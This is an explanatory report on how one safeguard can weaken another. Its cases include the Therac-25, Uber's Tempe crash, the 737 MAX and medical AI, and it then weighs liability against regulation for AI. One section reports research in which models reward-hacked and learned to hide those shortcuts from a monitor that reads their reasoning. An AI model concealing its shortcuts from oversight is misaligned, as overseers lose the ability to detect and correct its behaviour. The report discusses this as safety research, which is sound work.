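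The remaining response is to limit the damage, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues object that such measures can also delay failures or make their timing less predictable, and that some harms, such as deaths, are irreversible. But they concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a good idea, because they make the climber less likely to fall and she can grab them to slow herself if she does. Limiting which accounts and files an AI agent can reach works the same way. It prevents some failures and makes others smaller, even when the person supervising the agent has stopped paying attention.

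## Where has reliance on one safeguard weakened another?

Relying on one safeguard can weaken another in several ways besides making people take less care. An organisation may remove the second safeguard because it looks redundant. The people who operate it may stop paying attention or lose the skill they need. The first safeguard may distort the information that the second depends on. Or each party may assume that someone else is responsible for preventing the harm. There is at least one well-documented case of each, although the evidence for lost skill is weaker than for the others.

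### Interlocks that hid a software error

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Leveson and Turner report in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) that it gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, killing some of them. To produce X-rays, the machine fired a beam at a metal target, which absorbed most of the energy. This beam was about a hundred times stronger than the one used for electron treatment, and if the target was out of position, it hit the patient directly.

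The Therac-20, which preceded the Therac-25, had hardware interlocks that physically blocked the beam when parts were in the wrong place, whatever the software did. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided not to duplicate all of these interlocks in the Therac-25. It relied more on software for protection, including some reused from earlier machines. AECL's first safety analysis excluded software errors.

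At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator who corrected a typing mistake within about eight seconds could leave the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine set to fire its strong beam with no target in the way. Two patients died after overdoses there in 1986. The older Therac-20 had the same software error, but its hardware interlocks, which the Therac-25 lacked, prevented the overdose. After the Texas accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago looked for the error on a Therac-20 and found that the error had been blowing fuses when students typed carelessly.

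The interlocks had therefore protected patients while making the software look safer than it was. Suppose the software lets through one dangerous setting in 1,000 and the interlocks miss one in 1,000 of those, so that one in a million reaches a patient. If the manufacturer attributes this record to the software and removes the interlocks, a thousand times as many dangerous settings will reach patients. Leveson and Turner warn against this reasoning when they say that safety is a quality of the system in which software runs, not of the software itself.

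Leveson and Turner argue that the Therac-25 radiation accidents had causes beyond a software error. The machine showed cryptic error messages so often that operators got used to pressing a key and carrying on. AECL, the manufacturer, was slow to respond to complaints, and the American regulator had little experience with computerised medical devices. Hospital staff found the problems and pushed the company to act, so human judgement partly made up for a missing technical safeguard, though too late for the patients already injured.

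Correcting the known error did not make the machine safe. The last overdose, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, came from a different software error. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the machine then skipped a check on the position of its parts. AECL eventually added a hardware circuit that shut the beam off after a single pulse if it detected an unsafe level of radiation. Such a circuit can stop an overdose whichever software error causes it, as long as the circuit stays independent of the software. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

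### One distracted monitor in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

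Uber's test car was a modified Volvo with a factory-installed system that warned the driver of a collision and braked automatically. Uber turned this system off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. In October 2017, Uber had also finished replacing its two-person crews with a single operator. A new tablet had made the second person's note-taking easier, and the change let the company run more test cars.

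Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each switch it discarded the record of her movements. Its designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but then delayed braking for one second. Uber had included this delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. Even after the delay, the software would not brake hard if braking could make the crash less severe but not prevent it.

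The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down towards it for 34% of the 31.5 minutes the car had been moving on public roads. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

Automatic braking and a second operator, the two missing safeguards, would probably both have helped. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, and its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre got similar results with a real car and a moving dummy. A second operator would have made it harder for the first to watch television. If two operators each looked away 34% of the time, independently of each other, both would be looking away only about 12%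 of the time.

The operator had completed a three-week programme that used motorised dummies on a closed course to teach operators to watch for jaywalkers. She had since driven the route 73 times with the software in control. The NTSB attributed her distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine poorly because it seldom fails. The software was designed to rely on an alert operator, but its good record on most trips made operators less likely to stay alert.

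Uber could have noticed this from the cameras that filmed its operators. In the 11 months to February 2018, managers who examined the recordings identified 18 people who had broken the ban on phones. But managers usually looked only after somebody reported a problem, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's weak safety culture, the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

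By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and had put a second person back in the car. Solving the technical conflict that had justified turning the braking off took nine months or less. Uber had also started monitoring operators' attention in real time, and it limited its tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

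### Everyone counted on the pilots

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a false reading from one sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. The software's design, the pilots, their training, and certification by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) should have provided four layers of protection. Each was weaker than it looked because it depended on assumptions about the others.

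The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019) found that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted MCAS movement. Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the nose down, but had not simulated the sensor failure, which also set off several alarms in the real flights. Because it expected pilots to cope, Boeing rated the failure as less than catastrophic, which made it easier to justify letting MCAS act on a single sensor.

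The pilots, however, did not know that MCAS existed. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House transportation committee, describes how Boeing got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training short, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training. The committee's staff also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.

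The FAA, in turn, relied on Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing cited the subsystem's good performance in a military tanker as sufficient evidence of safety, although the MAX version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots. The Therac-25's manufacturer had made the same mistake, relying on software whose good record came from a machine with other protections.

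After the first crash, the FAA relied on the pilots again. It ordered airlines to remind them of the procedure for stopping unwanted nose-down movements, and left the planes in service while Boeing worked on the software. The committee's staff reported that an internal FAA analysis estimated up to 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody corrected the software. In the second crash, the pilots switched off the motor that MCAS was driving, as the procedure required. But the plane was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual wheel, and when they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

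These four layers partly depended on one another, though they looked like separate backups. Pilots could make up for a flaw in MCAS only if they had trained for it, the FAA could insist on that training only if it understood the flaw, and its understanding depended on what Boeing told it. One false assumption about pilots therefore weakened all four. Besides this assumption, other problems played a part. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor and poor records of a similar fault on the plane's previous flight.

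### Endoscopists after three months with AI

The best-known study of skill loss from medical AI covers a case where no safeguard had been removed and the AI tool had not failed. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen live. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

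The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted procedures (28.4%) before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. A fall of this size could matter to patients. *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death* (Corley and colleagues, 2014) found that each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk that the patient would later develop bowel cancer.

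The doctors knew when the software was off, so they can't have been relying on it to catch what they missed in those procedures. In Tempe, by contrast, the operator was relying on software that was running. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that regular use of AI had made the doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they had to decide without it. The effect could be a loss of skill or a change of habit, such as waiting for the software's box to appear before looking closely. The study can't show which it was, and the two would need different remedies.

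The study also can't establish that AI caused the drop. It was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. Venet Osmani, a medical AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that colonoscopies had risen from 795 before the software was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Doctors who examine many more patients may find less in each one because they are tired or rushed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures.

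The 734 procedures done *with* AI also support this doubt, because their detection rate was 25.3%, below the original 28.4%. In most randomised trials, such software has increased detection. If it was working normally in Poland, something else, such as workload or a change in the kind of patient, probably lowered detection in both groups. Or the doctors' own searching may have declined so far that the software no longer made up for it. A trial could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning some doctors to work without AI for several months and then testing every doctor in the trial unaided.

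There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. Compared with students who had no access to AI, those who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems but did 17% worse in an exam without it. The loss depended on how the tool helped, since a version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% without significantly lowering exam scores.

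Trained people may lose some abilities faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), by Casner and colleagues, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. They could still control the plane and scan its instruments well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If this also applies to people who use AI, they may still be able to carry out a procedure but lose some of the judgement that human safeguards depend on to notice when a machine is wrong.

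Whether a loss of skill outweighs the benefit of AI depends on how often people must work without it. Suppose that doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before AI is introduced, and afterwards in 34% with AI and 22% without it. If AI is available for a share *q* of procedures, their average detection rate is 34*q* + 22(1 − *q*) percent, which exceeds 28% only if *q* is greater than one half. A hospital that used AI for every patient would do better than before while the system worked, but its doctors would be a weaker backup than before if the system broke down or could not recognise a kind of growth.

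### A penalty that hid the evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives developers an additional safeguard, because a person or another model can check the reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. One such sign is a plan for *reward hacking*, which means earning a good grade by a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model might write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

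Google discovered that one of its safeguards had interfered with another, the monitoring of a model's written reasoning. In one training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well, so the model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less. Google disclosed the episode in October 2026, alongside Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

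Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

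Those last two figures are roughly the miss rates of a monitor that sees only the reasoning. Suppose the monitor catches every shortcut that the model mentions and none of the others. Out of 1,000 shortcuts, it would at first miss 112. If the 26% increase meant that the model now took 1,260 shortcuts, the monitor would miss about 459, four times as many. Yet a developer who tracked only the hacking terms would see a 61% fall and might conclude that the penalty was working. This is only a rough guide, because features associated with hacking are not a count of actual hacks.

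This run was small, was an accident rather than a planned experiment, and did not contribute to any production model. However, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning. That makes it less likely that the model had merely stopped discussing a habit it had already learned. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had also produced the effect deliberately, by penalising a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. With strong enough pressure, the model learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

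Google cited the episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The policy gives up one possible way to improve the models' behaviour so that Google can still observe it. The same conflict can arise with people. If a hospital punishes staff for every mistake they report, they may soon report fewer mistakes even if they make just as many.

### How to find a weakened safeguard

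Most of these cases involve more than one mechanism. In Tempe, Uber removed two layers of protection, the operator stopped watching, and Arizona left safety largely to the company. The table lists the clearest case of each mechanism, along with a check, suggested in hindsight, that might have exposed the problem earlier.

| Mechanism | Clearest case | A check that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
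| A layer removed as redundant | Therac-25 | Test the reused software with the older machine's interlocks disconnected and no patient present |
| Attention withdrawn | Uber in Tempe | Review a random sample of the videos that the company already recorded |
| Skill lost | Colonoscopy, if AI caused the drop | Schedule regular sessions without AI and compare detection rates |
| A signal corrupted | Google's training run | Count shortcuts in the finished work as well as in the reasoning |
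| Responsibility assumed to lie elsewhere | Boeing 737 MAX | Put ordinary airline pilots through the complete sensor failure in a simulator |

Most of these checks measure one safeguard without help from the others. A combined record cannot do this, because a strong layer hides the weakness of another while both are in place. Kroll and colleagues criticise the Swiss cheese model of safety for assuming that failures are random. The cases support this criticism, as people left one layer weak because they trusted another. Uber's managers removed the second person from the car partly because of the new tablet, and Boeing let MCAS depend on one sensor because it expected pilots to step in.

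### Breast screening with one reader fewer

Working with AI does not always make people less effective, at least in the results that matter to patients. The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening, half with AI support and half without. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026, *The Lancet*) reports the final results.

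In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read low-scoring scans and two read high-scoring ones. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI support and 73.8% without it, so the share they missed was about a quarter lower with AI. They raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, the AI group had needed 44% fewer readings.

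The trial added a technical safeguard but removed a human one, the second reader, from most scans, as Uber did when it removed the second operator from the car. Several differences may explain why the trial's results were better. A radiologist still read every scan, and the software sent the riskiest ones to a second reader. Reading scans is also an active task, whereas Uber's operator had to watch a car that usually needed no help. Before recommending the new arrangement, the researchers compared it with the old one, using cancers found later to identify what each had missed.

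The trial did not test whether the radiologists became worse at reading scans without AI, so it doesn't contradict the colonoscopy study. A screening programme could detect more cancer with AI every year while its radiologists' unaided skill declined. The programme would discover this decline only if it tested them without the software or if the software stopped working.

### Why these cases cannot show how common the problem is

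Investigators write about disasters, but seldom about organisations that dropped a check and suffered no harm. Suppose that 1,000 organisations come to rely on a new safeguard, that an older one weakens in 100 of them, and that five of those have a serious accident. Someone who reads the five accident reports will find a weakened safeguard in each, and would do so even if the older safeguard had weakened in only ten organisations, or in 900. We therefore cannot estimate how often safeguards weaken from five cases chosen because a safeguard seems to have weakened.

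A single case also isn't enough to work out how often reliance on one safeguard weakens another. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Operators may have looked at their phones on a few of those trips or on thousands, and Uber reviewed too few videos to know. The colonoscopy study and Google's training run started from measurements instead of accidents, but selection can affect these too, because a surprising loss is more likely to attract attention than a finding of no change.

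Cases can still show that something is possible, and sometimes what caused it. The Therac-20 had the same software error as the Therac-25 but also had interlocks, so comparing the two machines gives strong evidence that the Therac-25's lack of interlocks mattered. Volvo's simulations and Google's second training run provide similar evidence about causes. One good counter-example, such as the Swedish trial, is enough to refute the claim that adding AI to human judgement always reduces safety.

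To estimate how often safeguards weaken each other, researchers would have to choose a group of hospitals or companies before knowing the outcomes, then measure the older safeguard on its own before and after the new one arrived. Records of near misses would also help, because near misses are far more common than disasters. When students mistyped on a Therac-20, it blew fuses. Each blown fuse was a warning about the software, but nobody connected the fuses with the overdoses until patients in Texas had been hurt.

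## Can liability replace regulation, and how does law change the care others take?

Legal safeguards mostly work by giving people a reason to take more care, since a judge can't intercept a wrong dose or a fraudulent email. Law seldom stops harm as directly as the circuit that the Therac-25's manufacturer eventually added, which shut off a dangerous beam automatically. Regulation prescribes some of the care a firm must take, while liability leaves the firm to decide how much to take.

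Liability has two main forms. Under *strict liability*, a maker pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. In September 2026 several prominent American investors argued that liability could discipline AI developers without new regulation, in effect treating liability and regulation as substitutes in preventing harm. Economists have studied whether they are substitutes since the 1980s, mostly for factories, drugs and toxic waste.

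### Four tests, applied to an AI developer

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argued that the choice between liability and regulation should depend on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

The difference in what developers and regulators know mostly favours liability. A frontier developer, one that builds the most capable general-purpose models, has the training data, test results and engineers, so it can usually choose precautions better than an official can. But each developer sees mainly its own incidents, while a regulator that collects reports from all of them may notice a pattern. A firm may also know about a danger and fail to act on it. Years before the 737 MAX crashes, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had found a failure of MCAS, the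 plane's automated flight-control software, to be catastrophic.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when the possible harm is so large that the developer couldn't pay for it. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. A precaution that removed the risk for $300 million a year would leave society $700 million a year better off on average, but under liability alone it would leave the developer $200 million a year worse off.

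Some harms are much more likely than others to lead to a lawsuit. A pensioner who loses money to a cloned voice will rarely find out which model produced it. If only one victim in ten sues, the developer bears a tenth of the harm it causes. *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Schmitz, 2000) shows that courts could correct for this by dividing the harm by the probability of a suit, so that a $1 million injury would lead to $10 million in damages. This works only if the firm has the $10 million and the court can estimate how many victims did not sue.

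The administrative cost of regulation depends on how many firms there are, because a regulator has to examine careful and careless firms alike, whereas courts act only after somebody has been hurt. Examining a handful of frontier developers is cheap relative to the harm they might cause, but examining every business that puts a chatbot on its website would not be.

The tests give different answers for different harms. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, describes how Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused to honour. The airline lost after arguing that the bot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Liability suited this case because the customer knew whom to sue and the airline could easily pay. It works much less well for a catastrophe, because the developer could not pay, or for large numbers of small frauds, because few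 victims could trace them. An earlier version of Shavell's paper, *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), reached a similar conclusion about older industries, holding that liability should be the main control on activities that typically lead to ordinary injury suits, and that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints.

### How a modest rule helps an unpredictable court

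Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, offered a reason why governments often use both liability and regulation, as they do for new medicines. Firms can't be sure how much care a court will demand, and a safety standard can correct the mistakes this uncertainty causes. Economists had usually advised governments to pick whichever was cheaper to run. If someone cuts down a tree in their garden, the threat of a lawsuit from the neighbours costs less than a system of permits. For air pollution, a rule costs less than millions of lawsuits.

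In an invented example, a developer can spend between $2 million and $10 million on precautions. More spending reduces expected harm, and the sum of spending and expected harm is lowest at $6 million, so that is the best level for society. A negligence court will try to demand that amount, but nobody can predict its judgment. The developer thinks there is a 25% chance that the court will demand $2 million, 20% for $4 million, 10% for $6 million, 20% for $8 million and 25% for $10 million. On these odds, the court's average demand is $6 million, which is the right amount.

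The last three columns show what the developer expects to pay, counting both precautions and damages. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Spending on precautions | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost, liability alone | Developer's cost, $4m minimum | Developer's cost, $6m minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 11.0 | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| 4 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 8.1 | 9.5 | Not allowed |
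| 6 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 10.1 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

With liability alone, the developer spends $4 million. Spending another $2 million would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm. But because the developer might escape liability, the damages it expects to pay would fall by only about $1.9 million, which is less than the extra spending.

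Now a regulator sets a minimum of $4 million. Kolstad and colleagues assume that no court will then demand less than the minimum, though it may demand more. This rules out the most lenient standard a court might have applied and makes the others likelier. A developer that spends $4 million now has a 73% chance of losing in court, up from 55%, and its cheapest choice is now to spend $6 million. If the regulator instead set the minimum at $6 million, the developer would spend $8 million, which is too much. Without liability, the developer would spend only the minimum, so $6 million would be the right one. The regulator should therefore set a lower minimum when the developer also faces liability.

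In symbols, let *C*(*x*) be the cost of precautions *x*, *A*(*x*) the expected harm, *R*(*x*) the chance that a court finds *x* too little, and *q*(*x*) the probability density of the court's standard at *x*. The developer minimises *C*(*x*) + *A*(*x*)*R*(*x*), so it stops where

*C*′(*x*) = −*A*′(*x*)*R*(*x*) + *A*(*x*)*q*(*x*).

The left side is the cost of a little more care. The first term on the right is the harm avoided, multiplied by the developer's chance of having to pay for it. The second is the gain from being less likely to lose in court. When the legal standard is very uncertain, a little more care hardly changes the chance of losing, so the second term is small and the developer takes too little care. When the standard is fairly clear, the second term is large, because spending slightly more than the expected standard almost rules out losing. The developer then takes too much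 care, and a regulation that raises its precautions further adds to the excess.

Liability and regulation are thus complements if, according to Kolstad and colleagues, the legal standard is very uncertain, extra care is costly, or the firm expects courts to be lenient. In 1987 their example of high uncertainty was genetic engineering, where nobody yet knew what a reasonable precaution was, and their example of low uncertainty was the car accident. Courts have decided few cases about harm from AI agents, so frontier AI is presumably closer to genetic engineering. This also requires that courts refuse to treat compliance with regulation as a complete defence. Otherwise, the developer in the table would take only the minimum care the rule requires.

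Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, pointed out that the published argument used average harm where it should have used average harm in the cases the developer loses. The two can differ because a court that learns an accident was especially dangerous is also likely to demand more precautions. In the table, expected harm at $6 million of spending is $5 million. If harm averaged $8 million in the 45% of cases the developer loses, the developer would expect to pay $3.6 million in damages instead of $2.25 million, and would have more reason to be careful than the table suggests. The original result holds if courts award the harm expected beforehand rather than the harm that occurred, and if the chance of an accident doesn't depend on whatever shapes the court's view. These are mild assumptions for a theorem, but courts usually award actual losses.

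Schmitz later raised the more basic objection that the regulator in this model could set the minimum at the best level and abolish liability, so the model can't explain why anyone would want both regulation and liability. Shavell had given other reasons for using both. Injurers sometimes escape suit or can't pay, while a regulator imposes one standard on firms whose risks differ. Schmitz replied that courts could raise damages to make up for missing lawsuits, and that if every firm then had the same wealth, one of the two tools alone would always do at least as well as both together.

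Schmitz found a better case for using both liability and regulation when firms differ in wealth. A start-up with $1 million and a technology giant with $100 billion might each build a system capable of causing $50 million in harm. Liability makes the giant careful in proportion to the danger, but the start-up can lose only $1 million, so it treats all larger harms alike. A minimum standard makes the start-up take some care, and liability leads the giant to do more than the minimum when its system is more dangerous than average. The minimum should again be lower than it would be without liability, because it also applies to the giant's harmless products, where it adds cost for little benefit. No firm would need to face both if the law could set a standard for poor firms only, but Schmitz notes that courts might reject this as unequal treatment.

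### Should following the rules protect a firm from lawsuits?

Lawsuits can make firms take more care, but they can also drive away firms that would have done more good than harm. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that regulation can help by protecting such firms from courts' mistakes. Their main examples are new drugs and nuclear power plants, where the public may gain much more than the firm earns and the government can't make up the difference with a subsidy.

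Suppose an unsafe design has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident, and $6 million of precautions would cut that chance to 2%. A safe design has a 5% chance of causing such an accident, which precautions wouldn't change. A court can see whether a firm took precautions, but it misjudges whether the design is safe in one case out of four. Damages must be at least $80 million to make precautions worthwhile for a firm with an unsafe design, because 10% × 75% × $80 million is $6 million. A firm with a safe design that rightly skips precautions then faces expected damages of 5% × 25% × $80 million, or $1 million. If it expects to earn only $800,000 before damages, it will stay out of the market, even if its product would have been worth $10 million to the public after allowing for accidents.

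A regulator who examines the design beforehand and clears it can bring that firm back. If regulators never clear an unsafe design, clearance should end liability. If they sometimes do, Schwartzstein and Shleifer would still end liability for products that do more good than harm even when unsafe and used without precautions, to encourage the activity. For other products, they would keep reduced damages, low enough not to drive out safe firms but high enough to deter some of the unsafe ones. They suggest that full protection might suit vaccines and other medicines but not aeroplanes. American law divides products differently, since the Supreme Court has held that federal approval blocks many lawsuits over medical devices but not over drugs.

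Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. Its benefits may well spread far beyond the developer, and courts will probably make mistakes about a new technology. But full protection is also justified only if the regulator can tell safe systems from unsafe ones. With the 737 MAX, the FAA depended on Boeing for information and missed safety problems. If certification had ended Boeing's liability, the company would have had less reason to look for those problems itself. Until regulators can test AI systems independently, reduced damages for compliant developers seem safer than immunity.

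### When users can take care as well

Users of AI, as well as its makers, can often prevent harm, for example by checking an answer or keeping an agent away from their bank account. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put the cost of an accident on the *cheapest cost avoider*, whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. This rule works well when care by one side is enough, but it can go wrong when both sides should take care.

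Suppose a chatbot's tax advice causes each user an average of $100 of harm a year. The maker could halve this with extra testing that costs $20 per user. The user could also halve it by spending $15 worth of time checking the advice. If both act, the expected harm falls to $25 and the total cost, including the $35 spent on care, is $60, the lowest total they can achieve.

| Who pays for the harm | Maker tests? | User checks? | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total |
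|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, always | No | Yes | $15 | $50 | $65 |
| The maker, always | Yes | No | $20 | $50 | $70 |
| The maker, but only if it failed to test | Yes | Yes | $35 | $25 | $60 |

Without liability, the maker gains nothing from testing, at least if users can't tell a well-tested chatbot from a poorly tested one, but full compensation removes the user's incentive to check, a form of risk compensation created by the law itself. A negligence rule does better because a maker that has done reasonable testing owes nothing, so the user bears the remaining harm and has a reason to check. But this works only if the court knows how much testing was reasonable, so the rule is subject to the uncertainty that Kolstad and colleagues described.

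Splitting the loss equally doesn't produce the best result, which is for both the maker and the user to take care. If the user is already checking, the maker's testing would prevent another $25 of harm, but the maker's share of that saving is $12.50, less than the $20 cost of testing. If the maker is already testing, the user's share of the saving from checking is also $12.50, less than the $15 cost. Only one of them will take care, and it could be either. *Inadequate Compensation and Multiple Equilibria* (D'Antoni and Tabbach, 2013) finds the same kind of pattern when either side's care could prevent the harm and victims recover only part of their losses. A maker can keep skipping tests because users check, and those users keep checking because the product is untested. Varian's free-riding results are similar, though they don't involve courts.

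No payment can fully compensate for the worst harms, such as death, and people have reasons to avoid physical injuries whatever a court might award later. A commenter on *Principles for product liability with application to AI* objects that strict liability for one party would remove everyone else's incentive to take precautions. This claim is too strong for physical injuries but more plausible for a lost refund or a wrong hotel booking.

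In *The Complementary Role of Liability and Safety Regulation*, D'Antoni and Tabbach (2019) argue that regulation can also help when damages cover only part of the harm. They consider victims who can limit their own exposure to a danger, for example by not asking a chatbot about drug doses. A negligence rule gives these victims a reason to limit their exposure, because a careful maker owes them nothing. But if damages are incomplete, a maker may prefer to be careless and pay them. A minimum safety standard can then let courts demand more care than they could enforce without it.

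Suppose a maker can spend nothing, $24 or $52 per user on safety, which leaves expected harm of $100, $60 or $20. Spending $52 is best because it gives the lowest total of spending and harm. A court holds the maker liable if it spends less, but can make it pay for only half the harm. The maker then spends nothing, because it expects to pay $50 in damages, which is less than $52. If a regulator requires at least $24, spending only that much costs the maker $54, including $30 in expected damages. Spending $52 is now cheaper, so the regulator's minimum leads the maker to meet the court's higher standard.

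### Cash machines and search summaries

The best-known evidence on what happens when the law leaves users with the loss comes from cash machines. Ross Anderson, who helped found security economics, compared how American and British banks treated customers who denied making a withdrawal. In the United States, the bank had to refund the customer unless it could show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In one early case, *Judd v. Citibank*, a New York court rejected the bank's claim that its system could not have erred. British banks could generally insist that their systems were secure and leave the customer with the loss.

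Anderson and Tyler Moore's *The Economics of Information Security* (2006) reports that the British banks spent more on security than American banks and also suffered more fraud, though one would expect them to have saved money. Anderson argued that British staff became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. In 1994 a court convicted John Munden, a British policeman, of attempted fraud for disputing withdrawals from his account. He won his appeal after his building society refused to let the defence's expert examine its computers.

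The comparison fits the theory, though two countries are a small sample and their banks differed in other ways. Customers could protect their cards and PINs, but they couldn't inspect the bank's software. The American rule put the loss on the banks, which could find and fix faults in the system, though it didn't prevent all carelessness by customers.

A German court applied similar reasoning to AI in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI-written summaries above its search results. According to Schneier, the court rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves". Tests that year had found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries. If 10,000 people each spend two minutes checking a wrong summary, they use more than 330 hours between them, whereas Google could correct it once for everybody. Google is probably the cheapest cost avoider for such errors, but not for an answer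 that is wrong only because the user didn't mention something they knew, such as an allergy.

Some victims of AI mistakes have no chance to check the output. One of Google's AI summaries falsely said that the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac was a sex offender. MacIsaac, who has sued in Ontario, could not have prevented this by reading more carefully or taking an AI literacy course. Liability also gives Google a reason to improve the system, which readers' checking does not. Schneier argues that excusing companies for their AI's mistakes would reward them for replacing human writers, lawyers and doctors, since the companies or the professionals would have been liable for mistakes made by those people.

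Companies may respond to liability by redesigning a product so that the user is liable instead. Kessler (2026), in *The Real AI Fear*, describes how BMW and Mercedes won German approval for cars whose drivers could look away from the road until the car alerted them to take over. In 2026 both carmakers paused these systems and switched to ones that require the driver to keep watching. They cited costs, but Kessler believes liability was the real reason, because a court would probably blame the carmaker for a crash if the driver was allowed to look away, and the driver if they were required to watch. If so, liability kept a risky product off the road, but it also pushed the firms towards a design that depends on human attention, the safeguard that failed in Tempe.

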